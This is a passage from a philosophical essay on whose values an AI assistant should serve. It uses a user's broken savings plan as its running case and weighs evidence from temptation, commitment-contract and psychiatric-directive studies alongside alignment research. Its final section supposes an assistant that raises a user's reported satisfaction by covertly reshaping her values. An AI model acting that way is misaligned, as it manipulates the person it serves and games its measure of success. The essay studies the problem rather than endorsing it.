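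The most direct evidence comes from experiments by Karniol and Miller (1983), which Holton cites in a footnote. In these experiments, 158 third-graders could have a less attractive reward at once or a preferred reward if they waited. In one study, children who could see the preferred reward valued it less after ten minutes than they had at the start. A second study found this drop only when the children had valued the two rewards almost equally at first. In a third, the children gave up soonest in the conditions that had produced the largest drops. This is what we would expect from a judgement shift, since the children came to value the reward less before their self-control gave way.

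The result still doesn't closely match Lena's case. Rating one treat below another differs from judging it better to stop waiting, and a child who has waited for ten minutes may be learning that waiting is dull. It may also be reasonable to give up if an adult has been gone for longer than expected, because the wait could go on for much longer. The child would then have changed her beliefs about the facts but not her values.

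Walter Mischel's experiments are even less direct evidence of a shift. He and his colleagues told young children that they could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait for an adult to return and get two. Holton reports that children who could see either reward did far worse than those who could see neither, although Mischel had expected that seeing the reward for waiting would help. The successful children covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one fell asleep. Holton thinks the sight of the cookies led children to reconsider. It could equally have strengthened their desire without changing their opinion that two cookies were better than one.

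Nisan and Koriat (1984) gave children arguments for switching between an immediate reward and a delayed one. Three weeks later, those who had switched to the delayed reward tended to keep to that choice, while those who had switched to the immediate reward were more likely to go back. This gives some support to Watson's preference for calm judgements, at least if a judgement is better for lasting longer. But the children who switched to the immediate reward had been persuaded by arguments rather than tempted, and the difference may reflect how children's thinking develops.

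Read and van Leeuwen studied 200 adult employees of firms and institutions in Amsterdam. They asked each person to choose a free snack, to be delivered a week later, from apples, bananas, crisps, nuts and chocolate bars. Half chose just after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. The snacks were delivered at one of the same two times, which made four groups of 50. When the researchers returned, they let everyone choose again.

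Hunger affected the choices people made for the following week. Of the 100 who chose when hungry, 61 asked for an unhealthy snack, compared with 40 of the 100 who had just had lunch. People also took some account of how hungry they would be at the time of delivery. By the percentages that Read and van Leeuwen report, about 70 of the 99 people who had asked for fruit took an unhealthy snack a week later, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Even among people who had just had lunch on both occasions, 62 percent of those who had asked for fruit changed to something unhealthy.

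The researchers explain the switch by the extra weight people give to immediate benefits. Leaving out ordinary discounting, an option's present value is u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + …), where u₀ is its benefit now, u₁ and u₂ are its benefits in later periods, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that β is 0.5, and that fruit brings a benefit of 25 when eaten and 200 in the next period, while a chocolate bar brings 100 in each. If a person is about to eat, fruit is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and chocolate is worth 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, so she takes the chocolate. If both snacks are one period away, fruit is worth 0.5 × 225 = 112.5 and chocolate is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, so she asks for fruit.

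Her preference reverses although the benefits stay the same. But we can't tell from the formula whether β is part of her judgement or only the pull of what is close at hand. An employee who took a Mars bar may have thought it was now the better choice, or thought it worse and taken it anyway. Choosing the less healthy snack doesn't show that anyone had lapsed, either, because people can reasonably prefer chocolate mousse to dry cereal, all things considered, while knowing that the cereal is better for them.

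The experiment also provides little evidence about resolutions. Many people felt they ought to take the snack they had originally chosen, but the researchers told them they could have whatever they liked. Although this was a sensible way to measure what people wanted at that moment, it also removed any commitment they felt. Read and van Leeuwen nevertheless suggest that planning to eat healthily may help, because the groups that asked for more fruit in advance also took more. They noticed this pattern only afterwards, and people who ask for fruit may simply like it more.

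The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes a later study that tested whether hunger also makes people less patient about things other than food. People who had fasted for ten hours said whether they would prefer, for example, 5 candy bars now or 10 in four hours. They answered similar questions about money and song downloads, with delays of up to a year. Hunger made them much less patient about food and somewhat less patient about the rest, so it seems to change how people weigh the present against the future, as well as how attractive food looks. But this study also measured choices. A better test of Holton's claim would ask people which option they thought best all things considered, both just before they chose and again the next day.

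The evidence so far shows that temptation can change how much people value something, but not that it normally does. Karniol and Miller's work hints at when to expect this, since the children's valuations fell only when the rewards had started out close in value. If adults are similar, and Lena thinks the course far more valuable than the console, she is more likely to order the console against her judgement than to change her mind. One glass of wine, by contrast, makes little difference to the diner's month, so each evening's decision is close enough for her judgement to shift, though she is in no doubt about which month she would prefer.

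## Whether people stand by their earlier commitments

Bratman assumes that plans guide what people do, since a policy that never guided Lena's choices could hardly organise her life. His appeal to regret also assumes that people tend to side with their plans after a lapse. Watson assumes less, though he too expects a person's values to move her at least sometimes. Psychologists and economists have tested some of these assumptions in studies of exercise, diet and smoking. In psychiatry, some patients ask their doctors in advance to overrule their later wishes.

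### How well intentions predict action

Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, review research in which people state their intentions and later report or show what they did. Across 422 studies, the average correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.53, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Intentions therefore account for about 28 percent of the variation in behaviour (the correlation squared). Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, cite reviews that put the share between 18 and 23 percent. For exercise, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41, or about 17 percent of the variation.

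Some of these figures probably overstate how well intentions predict behavior, because many studies rely on what people say they did. According to one review that Conner and Norman cite, intention and a person's sense of control together explained 26 percent of the variation in self-reported physical activity, but only 12 percent when researchers measured the activity objectively. A correlation also doesn't show that the intention caused the action. Someone who has run every morning for years will intend to run and will do it, but the cause may be habit.

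Experiments are better evidence of cause, because researchers try to change some people's intentions and then see whether their behaviour changes. Sheeran and Webb report that medium-to-large changes in intention changed behaviour by only 0.36 standard deviations (d = 0.36). This means that the average person in the group with changed intentions does more of the intended behaviour than about 64 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

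The gap between intention and action comes mainly from people who intend to act and don't. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which 46 percent of those who intended to exercise did not. In *From Intention to Enactment* (2026), a study of 1,670 students, 35 percent of those who intended to exercise regularly said they weren't currently doing so.

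People sometimes fail to do what they intended without having changed their minds. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8 percent of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24 percent forgot when something divided their attention. Other people have second thoughts when the moment comes, or talk themselves into an indulgence. A count of who went to the gym doesn't separate these cases, though they reveal very different things about where someone stands. If Lena has forgotten her weeknight rule, a reminder would serve her on both Watson's account and Bratman's.

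Intentions predict behaviour best when they stay the same over time. Across seven studies, Conner and Norman report a correlation between intending to exercise and exercising of 0.60 for stable intentions and 0.27 for unstable ones. This fits Bratman's emphasis on stability, but part of the result is almost trivial. If a woman plans in January to run and gives up the plan in March, we should not expect her January intention to predict what she does in April.

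Researchers also didn't assign people to have stable intentions, so a firm view of what is worth doing may explain both the stability and the action. Intentions predict behaviour better when they rest on a person's own beliefs about the outcome than when they rest on social pressure, and better when her attitudes, her sense of control and the expectations of others all favour the same action. People therefore seem most likely to follow plans that their values support. Watson and Bratman agree about such plans, and none of these findings isolates a case like the savings rule that Lena kept after she had stopped seeing any point in it.

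Jekauc and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Most of this research compares different people, whereas an assistant needs to know about one person at different times. People with stronger intentions may exercise more on average, but it doesn't follow that Lena exercises more in the weeks when her intention is stronger. When researchers question the same people repeatedly, they find that intentions change a lot. Changes within individuals accounted for about half of the variation in intentions to exercise in one study and 71 percent in another.

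People's daily intentions can vary even when they have a settled policy. Someone with a firm policy of running three times a week, for example, will intend to run on Monday and not on Tuesday. To tell whether the policy itself has changed, researchers would need to ask about it as well as about each day's intentions.

People who expect to regret not acting are also more likely to follow through. Conner and Norman cite a study in which people's intentions better predicted their visits to a sports centre if they were asked about this regret before being asked about their intentions. So if an assistant asks Lena how she will feel on Friday, that may change what she does on Thursday. The finding suggests that thinking about regret can help people stick to their plans. It does not suggest that they are right to defer to that regret, which Bratman's regret condition requires.

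### If-then plans

An if-then plan, which psychologists also call an implementation intention, ties an action to a particular situation. Lena might plan that if she wants to buy something after nine in the evening, she will put it on a list for Saturday. An early meta-analysis by Gollwitzer and Sheeran found that such plans helped people reach their goals, with an effect size of d = 0.65, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (2021). With an effect of that size, the average person with a plan does better than about 74 percent of people without one.

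Some later estimates are much smaller. For healthy eating, *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (2026) lists estimates of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26 from successive reviews. The last falls to 0.12 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes. At 0.12, the average planner does better than only about 55 percent of people without a plan. However, these reviews included other kinds of planning, so they don't isolate the effect of if-then plans.

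*The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (2026) puts the average effect of if-then plans at 0.31 on a similar scale. Leaving out small studies with unusually large effects lowers it to 0.18, while leaving out studies at high risk of bias raises it to 0.52. The plans probably help, but it is hard to say by how much.

If-then plans tend to work better for people who are strongly motivated to reach the goal, which again suggests that a plan's effect depends partly on the motivation behind it. They are also supposed to work by making the response nearly automatic once the situation arises. This makes them awkward evidence for Bratman, because his self-governing policies shape a person's deliberation, whereas a well-rehearsed if-then plan may let her act without deliberating. A waiter could drill himself to apologise whenever a customer complains, and do it without fail, while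 thinking that most of the complaints are nonsense. His plan would then guide his behaviour without reflecting his own view of the complaints.

### Abstract values and everyday behaviour

Psychologists who study values usually ask people how important broad aims such as tradition, achievement or excitement are to them. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) reports three studies that compared such ratings with common behaviours that express each value. Tradition and stimulation (novelty and excitement) were strongly related to the matching behaviour. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related, and achievement, benevolence, security and conformity only marginally.

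Going by these results, an assistant would learn more about Lena's behaviour from her rating of excitement than from her rating of achievement, though the course presumably has more to do with achievement. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues agree that relations between values and behaviour are usually weak to moderate, but they found stronger ones among people who gave the value more importance. They too relied on people's own reports of what they do.

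Intentions therefore seem to predict behaviour better than abstract values do, but the comparison is rough. It draws on different people and behaviours, and researchers usually ask about an intention to do the specific action they later measure. An intention to go running on Friday should predict a run on Friday better than a general regard for health does. Watson's theory also isn't about general ratings of values, since a person's valuational system yields judgements about what to do in her situation.

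A fairer comparison is between intentions and a person's attitude to the particular action, meaning how favourably she evaluates it. Sheeran and Webb report that intentions also predict behaviour better than these attitudes do. This gives some support to Bratman's claim that settling on an option adds something to thinking well of it, at least as a cause of action. Watson can accept the finding, because he never claimed that a person's values are the best predictor of her behaviour.

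### Smokers who staked their own money

Some people make it costly for themselves to abandon a plan. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a commitment contract with 2,000 smokers on Mindanao in the Philippines. A local bank's representatives approached smokers in the street and offered the contract to a random selection of them. Smokers who signed deposited at least 50 pesos, about $1, and could add to the deposit but not withdraw it for six months. The bank returned the money if they then passed a urine test for nicotine, and gave it to charity if they failed or didn't take the test.

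Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 signed, or 11 percent. Even among those who said they wanted to stop smoking straight away, only about one in six signed, based on the percentages that Giné and colleagues report. Some who declined may have distrusted the bank or been short of money. But an assistant can't infer from Lena's savings plan that she would want anyone to hold her to it.

The researchers tested people again after 12 months, at a day or two's notice and with no deposits at stake. Those who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which roughly 9 to 15 percent passed. The range reflects different assumptions about the many people whom the bank couldn't find or who refused the test. Among the 83 who signed, the results were as follows:

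| Result at six months | Passed at 12 months | Failed or not tested at 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Passed: 29 | 14 | 15 |
| Failed or not tested: 54 | 7 | 47 |

The benefit of signing is less certain than the headline figure suggests. If everyone who missed the 12-month test was still smoking, the estimated effect is 3.5 points, and 3.5 percent of 781 is about 27 extra people who had stopped. But only 21 of the signers passed. So either chance accounts for some of the difference, or the offer also helped people who turned it down, perhaps by making them think about quitting, a possibility that Giné and colleagues allow. Most signers also had a weekly visit from a deposit collector, and the trial can't separate the effect of the visits from that of the money. (Karlan was president of stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts, and Zinman was on its research advisory board, as the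 paper discloses.)

Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman could each explain why a smoker signs. He may want his desire to quit to be the one he acts on, judge that quitting is worthwhile, or have a policy of not giving in to cravings. His signature doesn't show which of these is true, and he may have signed for another reason. One man told the researchers three years later that he had first signed up to save for his wife's cancer medicine.

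Keeping to the contract isn't clear evidence of a smoker's standpoint either. While his money is at stake, he might hold out just to get it back, even if he no longer cares about quitting. The 14 signers who passed both tests are better evidence, since they had no money at stake by the second one. Another client passed and recovered her savings, then relapsed soon after the first year. She worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes, and she said that fear of losing her money had kept her from accepting them during the contract. When the researchers interviewed her, she was smoking about 20 a day. She tentatively planned to quit within a year but wasn't sure she would sign again, so she still seemed to favour quitting without favouring the contract as a way to enforce it.

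The trial also tested a milder intervention, in which the bank gave another group of smokers wallet-sized pictures of the damage smoking does. Almost everyone accepted the cards, but a year later only 40 percent remembered them and knew where they were, and the cards had no significant effect on quitting. They showed health risks and didn't remind smokers of their own plans, so the result doesn't rule out that such a reminder would help Lena.

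### Commitments that leave people worse off

The 54 signers who failed or missed the six-month test lost their deposits. Clients who failed had saved an average of about 277 pesos ($5.50), which the researchers roughly estimated to be a tenth of a month's income. A smoker who loses that much and goes on smoking as before is worse off than if he had never signed, judged by either his wish to quit or his wish to smoke.

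Giné and colleagues suggest that some of these clients may have overestimated their self-control, or failed to foresee how strong their cravings would be. Others may have known the risk and wanted to seriously try to quit. Those who failed had paid in less than those who passed, which limited their losses, and several said they had at least cut down. The researchers also mention a study in which 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their own coursework. These deadlines improved their work but weren't necessarily the best ones.

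So people can commit themselves sincerely and still choose badly. Bratman never says that a policy must be wise to represent where someone stands, so this doesn't refute him. But an assistant could faithfully enforce a plan and leave the user poorer and no closer to the goal that led her to make it. The researchers tested the smokers' urine but didn't measure their attitudes, so they can't say how many of those who failed still sided with the contract. Some may have still wanted to quit, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and others may have decided after a month that they liked smoking.

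### Directives for a future illness

During severe episodes of mania or depression, people with bipolar disorder often refuse treatment they would accept when well. In a self-binding directive, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, a person instructs clinicians to treat her during a future severe episode even if she refuses at the time. Following such a directive is the closest current practice to serving someone's past self against her present one.

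*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a 2017 online survey sent out by the charity Bipolar UK. Of 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder, 719 (77 percent) thought self-binding directives were definitely or probably a good idea, 13 percent were undecided and 10 percent were against. Among the 565 people whose written reasons were analysed, 62 percent had been in hospital for their mental health at least once, and a third had been formally detained.

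The survey has serious limits. Only 5.6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed it or a parallel survey for carers, and those who replied were mostly white British, female and well educated. The question opened with the statement that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. Respondents then had to say whether others should respect a care plan that the person no longer agrees with during an episode, but the wording did not make clear that this could mean treatment by force.

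Of the 463 people who gave reasons in favour, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking or their decisions. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment in time (58) or gaining control or autonomy (36). One person in this last group had given staff permission to detain them if necessary and wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Another described a judgement shift during episodes, when they became convinced that suicidal thoughts were "my true desires", and said they felt very grateful afterwards not to have acted on them.

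About half of the 65 people who gave reasons against directives had practical worries, for example that a plan might be out of date by the time anyone used it. Twenty-six said their thinking when unwell could still be valid, and 26 raised objections such as a threat to their rights or self-respect. One wrote that even when mad, "I'm still a human and have the right to make decisions". Another enjoyed being manic, felt happy and productive, and thought the most destructive behaviour came with depression. A directive that treated every episode alike would misrepresent this person, who has a settled and apparently calm view in favour of some episodes.

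Most of the reasons in favour concern which state of mind judges better, not which decision came first. They are closer to Watson's appeal to what a person values in a cool moment than to Bratman's idea that a policy has authority because it organises a person's life. Bratman could answer that the directive is a policy about which of one's future judgements to count. The survey can't settle this, because someone who trusts the judgement she has when well would have reason to write the same directive on either account.

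The respondents also mostly seemed to assume that doctors would overrule them only once they had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Gergel and colleagues contrast this with proposals to apply directives regardless of capacity, or to put a person's long-term values above those she holds when unwell. Lena is tired on Thursday night and has been looking at advertisements, but she can still understand and weigh a decision about a games console, so the survey gives an assistant almost no support for refusing her order. The practice is controversial even for severe illness, and the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has called for an end to all involuntary treatment, though it supports people's right to plan ahead.

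Approving of directives in a survey is also much easier than writing one. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar* (2020) reviews two British surveys of people with bipolar. Only about 11 percent in one and 17 percent in the other had made a formal advance statement requesting treatment, and 10 and 6 percent, respectively, had made a formal refusal. These were ordinary advance decisions, not self-binding ones, and some people may never have heard that they could make them.

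Newer studies draw on people's experience of self-binding directives. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed service users and professionals in the Netherlands, where the law has provided for these directives since 2008. For *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (2022), Potthoff, Finke and colleagues interviewed 17 users, relatives and professionals in Germany and held a focus group with five researchers. Such interviews can reveal benefits and dangers that a questionnaire would miss, but they can't show how often people stand by a directive after doctors have used it.

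The most direct test would ask the same people about their directive when they write it, during an episode if possible, and after they recover. Gergel and colleagues mention a few studies in which a substantial proportion of psychiatric patients later thought their involuntary treatment had been justified. Those patients hadn't necessarily asked for it in advance, so their answers show that people can come to approve of treatment they refused, but not that they stand by an earlier plan. Continued objections are harder to interpret, because the patients may still be unwell or may have been right to refuse.

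## What AI researchers and developers ask an assistant to serve

A patient uses a self-binding directive to tell doctors which of her conflicting wishes to follow. Companies that build AI assistants make a similar choice for millions of users, usually without asking them. Most of the research on this choice is in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human wishes or values. This research rarely mentions Watson or Bratman, but several of its proposals resemble Watson's view or Bratman's.

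### Six possible targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might serve. The last column below adds the closest match for each among the philosophical accounts.

| Target | What the assistant does | A difficulty | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Exactly what the user tells it | A literal reading can defeat the purpose, as King Midas found | The bare request |
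| Expressed intentions | What she means by the instruction | She may intend something misinformed or harmful | One intention, apart from her other plans |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Behaviour also reflects addiction and low expectations | Watson's motivational system |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Such a person could still want to harm herself | Smith's account of valuing |
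| Interests | What is objectively good for her | Serving them could wrong someone else | None |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | Somebody must choose whose values count | Watson's value judgements, in part |

The word "intentions" is misleading here, because Gabriel is thinking of the gap between what people say and what they mean. An assistant that serves Lena's expressed intentions in this sense won't order a console with a foreign plug. Bratman's intentions also include her standing plan to pay for the course. Gabriel cites Bratman in a footnote for the point that plans are typically partial, and suggests that a fast-moving AI system could face choices on which a person's explicit intentions give it incomplete guidance. On Thursday night, however, Lena's explicit plan conflicts with her explicit order.

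The term "values" is misleading too. Gabriel defines values roughly as facts about what is good and what ought to be promoted, and he builds a moral target on them, but Lena's regard for the course isn't a moral view. He adds, however, that in practice an AI system could only follow people's beliefs about value, which brings the target closer to Watson's.

Smith's account relies on Lena's own belief about what she would want, so it is slightly different from serving her informed preferences. An assistant that serves her informed preferences has to judge for itself what she would want, and she may disagree.

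Watson would object that relying on revealed preferences treats whatever moves a person as what she stands for. Gabriel also makes the technical objection that many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, so an assistant can't infer Lena's preferences from her order history without making assumptions about how rational she is.

He prefers principles that combine several targets, such as letting people direct an AI system as they wish unless this would harm others. Such a principle limits what Lena can ask an assistant to do to other people, but it doesn't help decide what to do about a $650 order that affects only her.

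### From preferences to the values behind them

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a user's preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. It first criticizes how AI systems learn preferences from choices. In a common model, people usually choose what they prefer but make random mistakes. The probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option.

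Suppose that saving is worth 7.2 to Lena and buying the console 6.2. With β = 1, the model gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e), or about 27 percent, that she will buy, and a purchase counts as a slip. But if she buys something on nine Thursday nights out of ten, fitting the model to her choices implies that buying is worth about 2.2 more to her than saving, because the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. The model cannot represent someone who regularly does what she thinks is worse.

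Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that mistakes are often systematic, and they discuss attempts to learn people's biases along with their preferences. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if a system favours simpler explanations, it can't use behaviour alone to rule out absurd ones, such as that a person is trying to get what she wants least. Lena's own remarks about her spending would help an assistant interpret it more than another year of receipts would.

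Preferences also change. If Lena learns that the course has a poor reputation, an assistant can serve the preference she has once she is informed. But she may also drift away from an interest or deliberately take up a new way of life without becoming better informed. One proposal is to add up the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this raises the question of how to weight the selves, and ignores the practical unity that makes them one person. Bratman would agree, since he thinks policies help create that unity.

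They propose replacing preferences with the ideal of a good assistant, to be worked out by the people the assistant affects. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a user wants, and it understands that her preferences often derive from her values and that those values can take priority over her immediate requests. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best.

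The priority they give to values is close to Watson's view, particularly as they use the word mainly for evaluative concepts and judgements. Their advice on hard choices fits Bratman, who thinks that a person often has to settle such questions by committing herself. But he would add that once Lena has chosen the course over an equally attractive year abroad, an assistant that remains neutral between them in the following months is ignoring her decision.

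### Values as policies of attention

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, offer a definition of values that an interviewer can use. They start from the criteria a person pays attention to when she makes a choice. Some are instrumental, such as whether a restaurant is open. She regards others as part of living well, such as whether the restaurant is quiet enough for an intimate talk with an old friend. They call criteria of the second kind "constitutive attentional policies", and define a value as a set of them that people often use together.

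This definition combines elements of both accounts, although Klingefjord and colleagues say they drew on other philosophers, including Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. A value shapes how someone deliberates without dictating the outcome, as in Bratman's account, and it has to be connected with her idea of a good life, as in Watson's. The savings rule that Lena kept after she saw no point in it would presumably fail the second condition, however firmly it guided her attention.

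They tested a method for collecting values on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three contentious questions that a user might put to a chatbot. One, for example, came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the reply should attend to. If someone answered with a slogan, it could ask about a time they had lived by the value or someone they admired for it. It then summarised the value on a card, which they could edit. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 percent produced a card.

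Participants then read short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which someone moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers defined becoming wiser as adopting a new value that clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with other things that matter, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that situation. The judgements produced a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links. Afterwards, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

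These figures show that people liked the process, but not that the cards describe how anyone lives, because the researchers didn't compare any card with its author's behaviour. Klingefjord and colleagues also warn that GPT-4's stories may have swayed people's judgements, which is a serious possibility because the stories are meant to make each change look like plausible progress.

The participants were also deciding how a chatbot should reply to a stranger, which is a different task from assisting a single user. Lena's assistant could use the interview to find out what she cares about, but using the graph would bring in other people's opinions about which of her values is wiser. If it asked only Lena, her answer might depend on which night it asked. During a judgement shift, she could sincerely say that learning to enjoy herself, after all that saving, was a gain in wisdom.

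### Later proposals

These two groups collaborated on *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which calls for "thick models of value" with enough structure to separate enduring values from fads, addictions and the effects of social pressure. A list of preferences can't do this, because it shows the same ranking of career over relationships whether someone is ambitious or is giving in to her family.

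Economists have tried to repair preferences by leaving out choices made under distorting conditions. Edelman and colleagues reply that we can't tell from the preferences themselves which conditions are distorting. Watson faces the same difficulty in saying what makes a moment cool. Their own solution is to pick out what most people would recognise as legitimate values, as opposed to mere tastes. But Rafael's football could easily end up among the tastes, even though he plans his summers around it. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

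*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) holds that people often make short-term compromises but tend to return to their values over longer periods. For example, an employee who values honesty withholds information from a client during negotiations on her manager's instructions. A virtual assistant that learned only from those negotiations would misjudge her. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide people through a reflective dialogue, on the view that they often form preferences by reflecting and don't have them ready to report. This is a practical version of Watson's cool moment, although the assistant now helps to produce the judgement it will serve.

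Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and identities, and abstract values. The third layer includes both the plans and lasting intentions that Bratman discusses and the higher-order preferences about which motives should govern action that Frankfurt discusses. The top layer consists of broad orientations such as security and achievement, which are far more general than Watson's judgements about what to do. Listing the layers doesn't settle which of them represents the user when they conflict.

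### What the developers have written

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to look past a person's immediate request to her underlying goals, to respect her right to make decisions within her own purview, and to care about her long-term well-being. People may rely on Claude, but it matters whether they would endorse that reliance if they reflected on it.

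The test of reflection resembles Watson's cool moment, or perhaps Frankfurt's hierarchy, because it concerns a person's attitude to her own way of doing things. Attending to underlying goals is closer to Bratman's view that a request is often one step in a larger plan. Concern for well-being corresponds to Gabriel's target of interests and is not part of Watson's or Bratman's account. These aims could favour different responses to Lena on Thursday.

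The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec asks a model to follow explicit instructions and address what the user implies, without overstepping. It also forbids the model to steer the user towards its own agenda. The first requirement is closest to Gabriel's expressed intentions. The second protects whatever standpoint the user has, without specifying what it consists of. None of these resemblances is evidence that Watson or Bratman influenced either company.

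Edelman and colleagues class the Model Spec, along with Anthropic's earlier method of training models on written principles, as "values-as-text". They object that such documents leave open what values are, and that developers must keep patching vague principles when these fail in new situations. The worry is reasonable, but a document based on one theory of valuing would repeat that theory's mistakes, such as the 1975 account's neglect of attachments like Rafael's.

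### Bratman's theory in software

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman and two AI researchers, David Israel and Martha Pollack, described an architecture for agents with limited time to think. It became a model for software called belief-desire-intention systems. Such a system stores beliefs about the world, desires or goals, and, separately, intentions, which are the plans it has adopted.

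Intentions influence the system's choices mainly by filtering new options. When an option comes up, the system checks whether it is compatible with existing plans, and normally drops it without further thought if it isn't. A second mechanism can override the filter when an option looks important enough. The system then deliberates about the options that get through, weighing them against the alternatives.

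Lena's plan screened out the $900 holiday in much the same way, whereas a broken boiler in January would trigger the override. The designer has to decide how sensitive to make the override. If it is too sensitive, the system spends its time rethinking its plans, but if it is not sensitive enough, the system will stick to the plan and leave the boiler broken.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later distinguished three ways an agent can be committed to its intentions. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up the intention if it comes to believe that success is impossible. An open-minded agent also gives it up if it is no longer among the agent's goals. Lena's savings rule shows the difference. After her employer has paid the fee, a blindly committed or single-minded agent that intended to save $4,000 would keep saving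 until it had the full amount. Only the open-minded agent would stop once it found that it no longer wanted the money for anything.

In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff measured how commitment to a plan affects an agent's performance. They used Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and vanish and an agent scores points by reaching them in time. Bold agents finished a plan before reconsidering it, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. When the grid changed fast, the cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a plan would fail or that a better opportunity had come up.

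These old experiments support Bratman's practical case for stable plans and show its limits. They have little to do with temptation, because in Tileworld the holes change but the agent's scoring doesn't. In a judgement shift, Lena comes to value the course and the console differently, though neither has changed.

The architecture also concerns the artificial agent's own plans. A programmer could build an assistant that always kept track of its own intentions but still obeyed every late-night order. To serve Lena's plans, the assistant would also need to represent them, and to treat them as more than predictions of what she will ask for next.

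### When the assistant changes its own target

All of these proposals assume that the user has something for the assistant to serve, but an assistant that talks to her every day can also change what that is. Suppose it aims to maximise how satisfied Lena says she is at Christmas, on a scale from 0 to 10. If it helps her save, she has a 60 percent chance of getting on the course and reporting 8. Otherwise she reports 2, so her score is 5.6 on average. If it spends the autumn persuading her to care less about qualifications and more about games, which it can order in minutes, she reports 7. The second approach scores higher, though it would have appalled her in September.

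The result is a problem for both Watson and Bratman, because their coherence accounts ignore how an attitude arose. On these accounts, Lena's new view is her own if she holds it calmly and honestly, or if she has made it her policy. Watson's test of what she values in a cool moment excludes a craving that will be gone by Friday, but not a lasting change. Bratman's account may have more trouble, because the longer she keeps an implanted policy, the more of her life it organises, and the stronger the case for counting it as her own.

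Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see the same danger in optimising for a person's current preferences. They think avoiding it would require a way to tell legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones, and report that Carroll and colleagues found no obvious way to do this.

One candidate comes from research on persuasion. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish rational persuasion, which uses open argument and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. Rational persuasion leaves a person able to understand and endorse her change of mind, whereas she feels "played" if she discovers she was manipulated. So if an assistant shows Lena the graduates' employment figures and she drops the course, the decision is hers. But if it has learned that she is suggestible at eleven at night and waits until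 then to mention consoles, her decision isn't clearly her own.

The distinction depends on how the attitude arose, which a purely coherentist account can't capture. But Jones and Bergen admit that there may be no clear line, for instance when someone selects true facts to support a case. This difficulty applies to assistants, which have to select facts in every reply.

The assistant can't avoid influencing Lena's preferences either. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research in which people's preferences depended on how someone asked about them, and in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. So even a neutral question about the console may help form Lena's view of it. Some influence is also welcome, since she might ask the assistant to help her enjoy studying. Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should regulate the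 influence rather than try to eliminate it, and that changes in a person's values should meet certain conditions, including that she endorses them on reflection. Her endorsement isn't enough by itself, because an assistant that can change what she values can probably change what she endorses.

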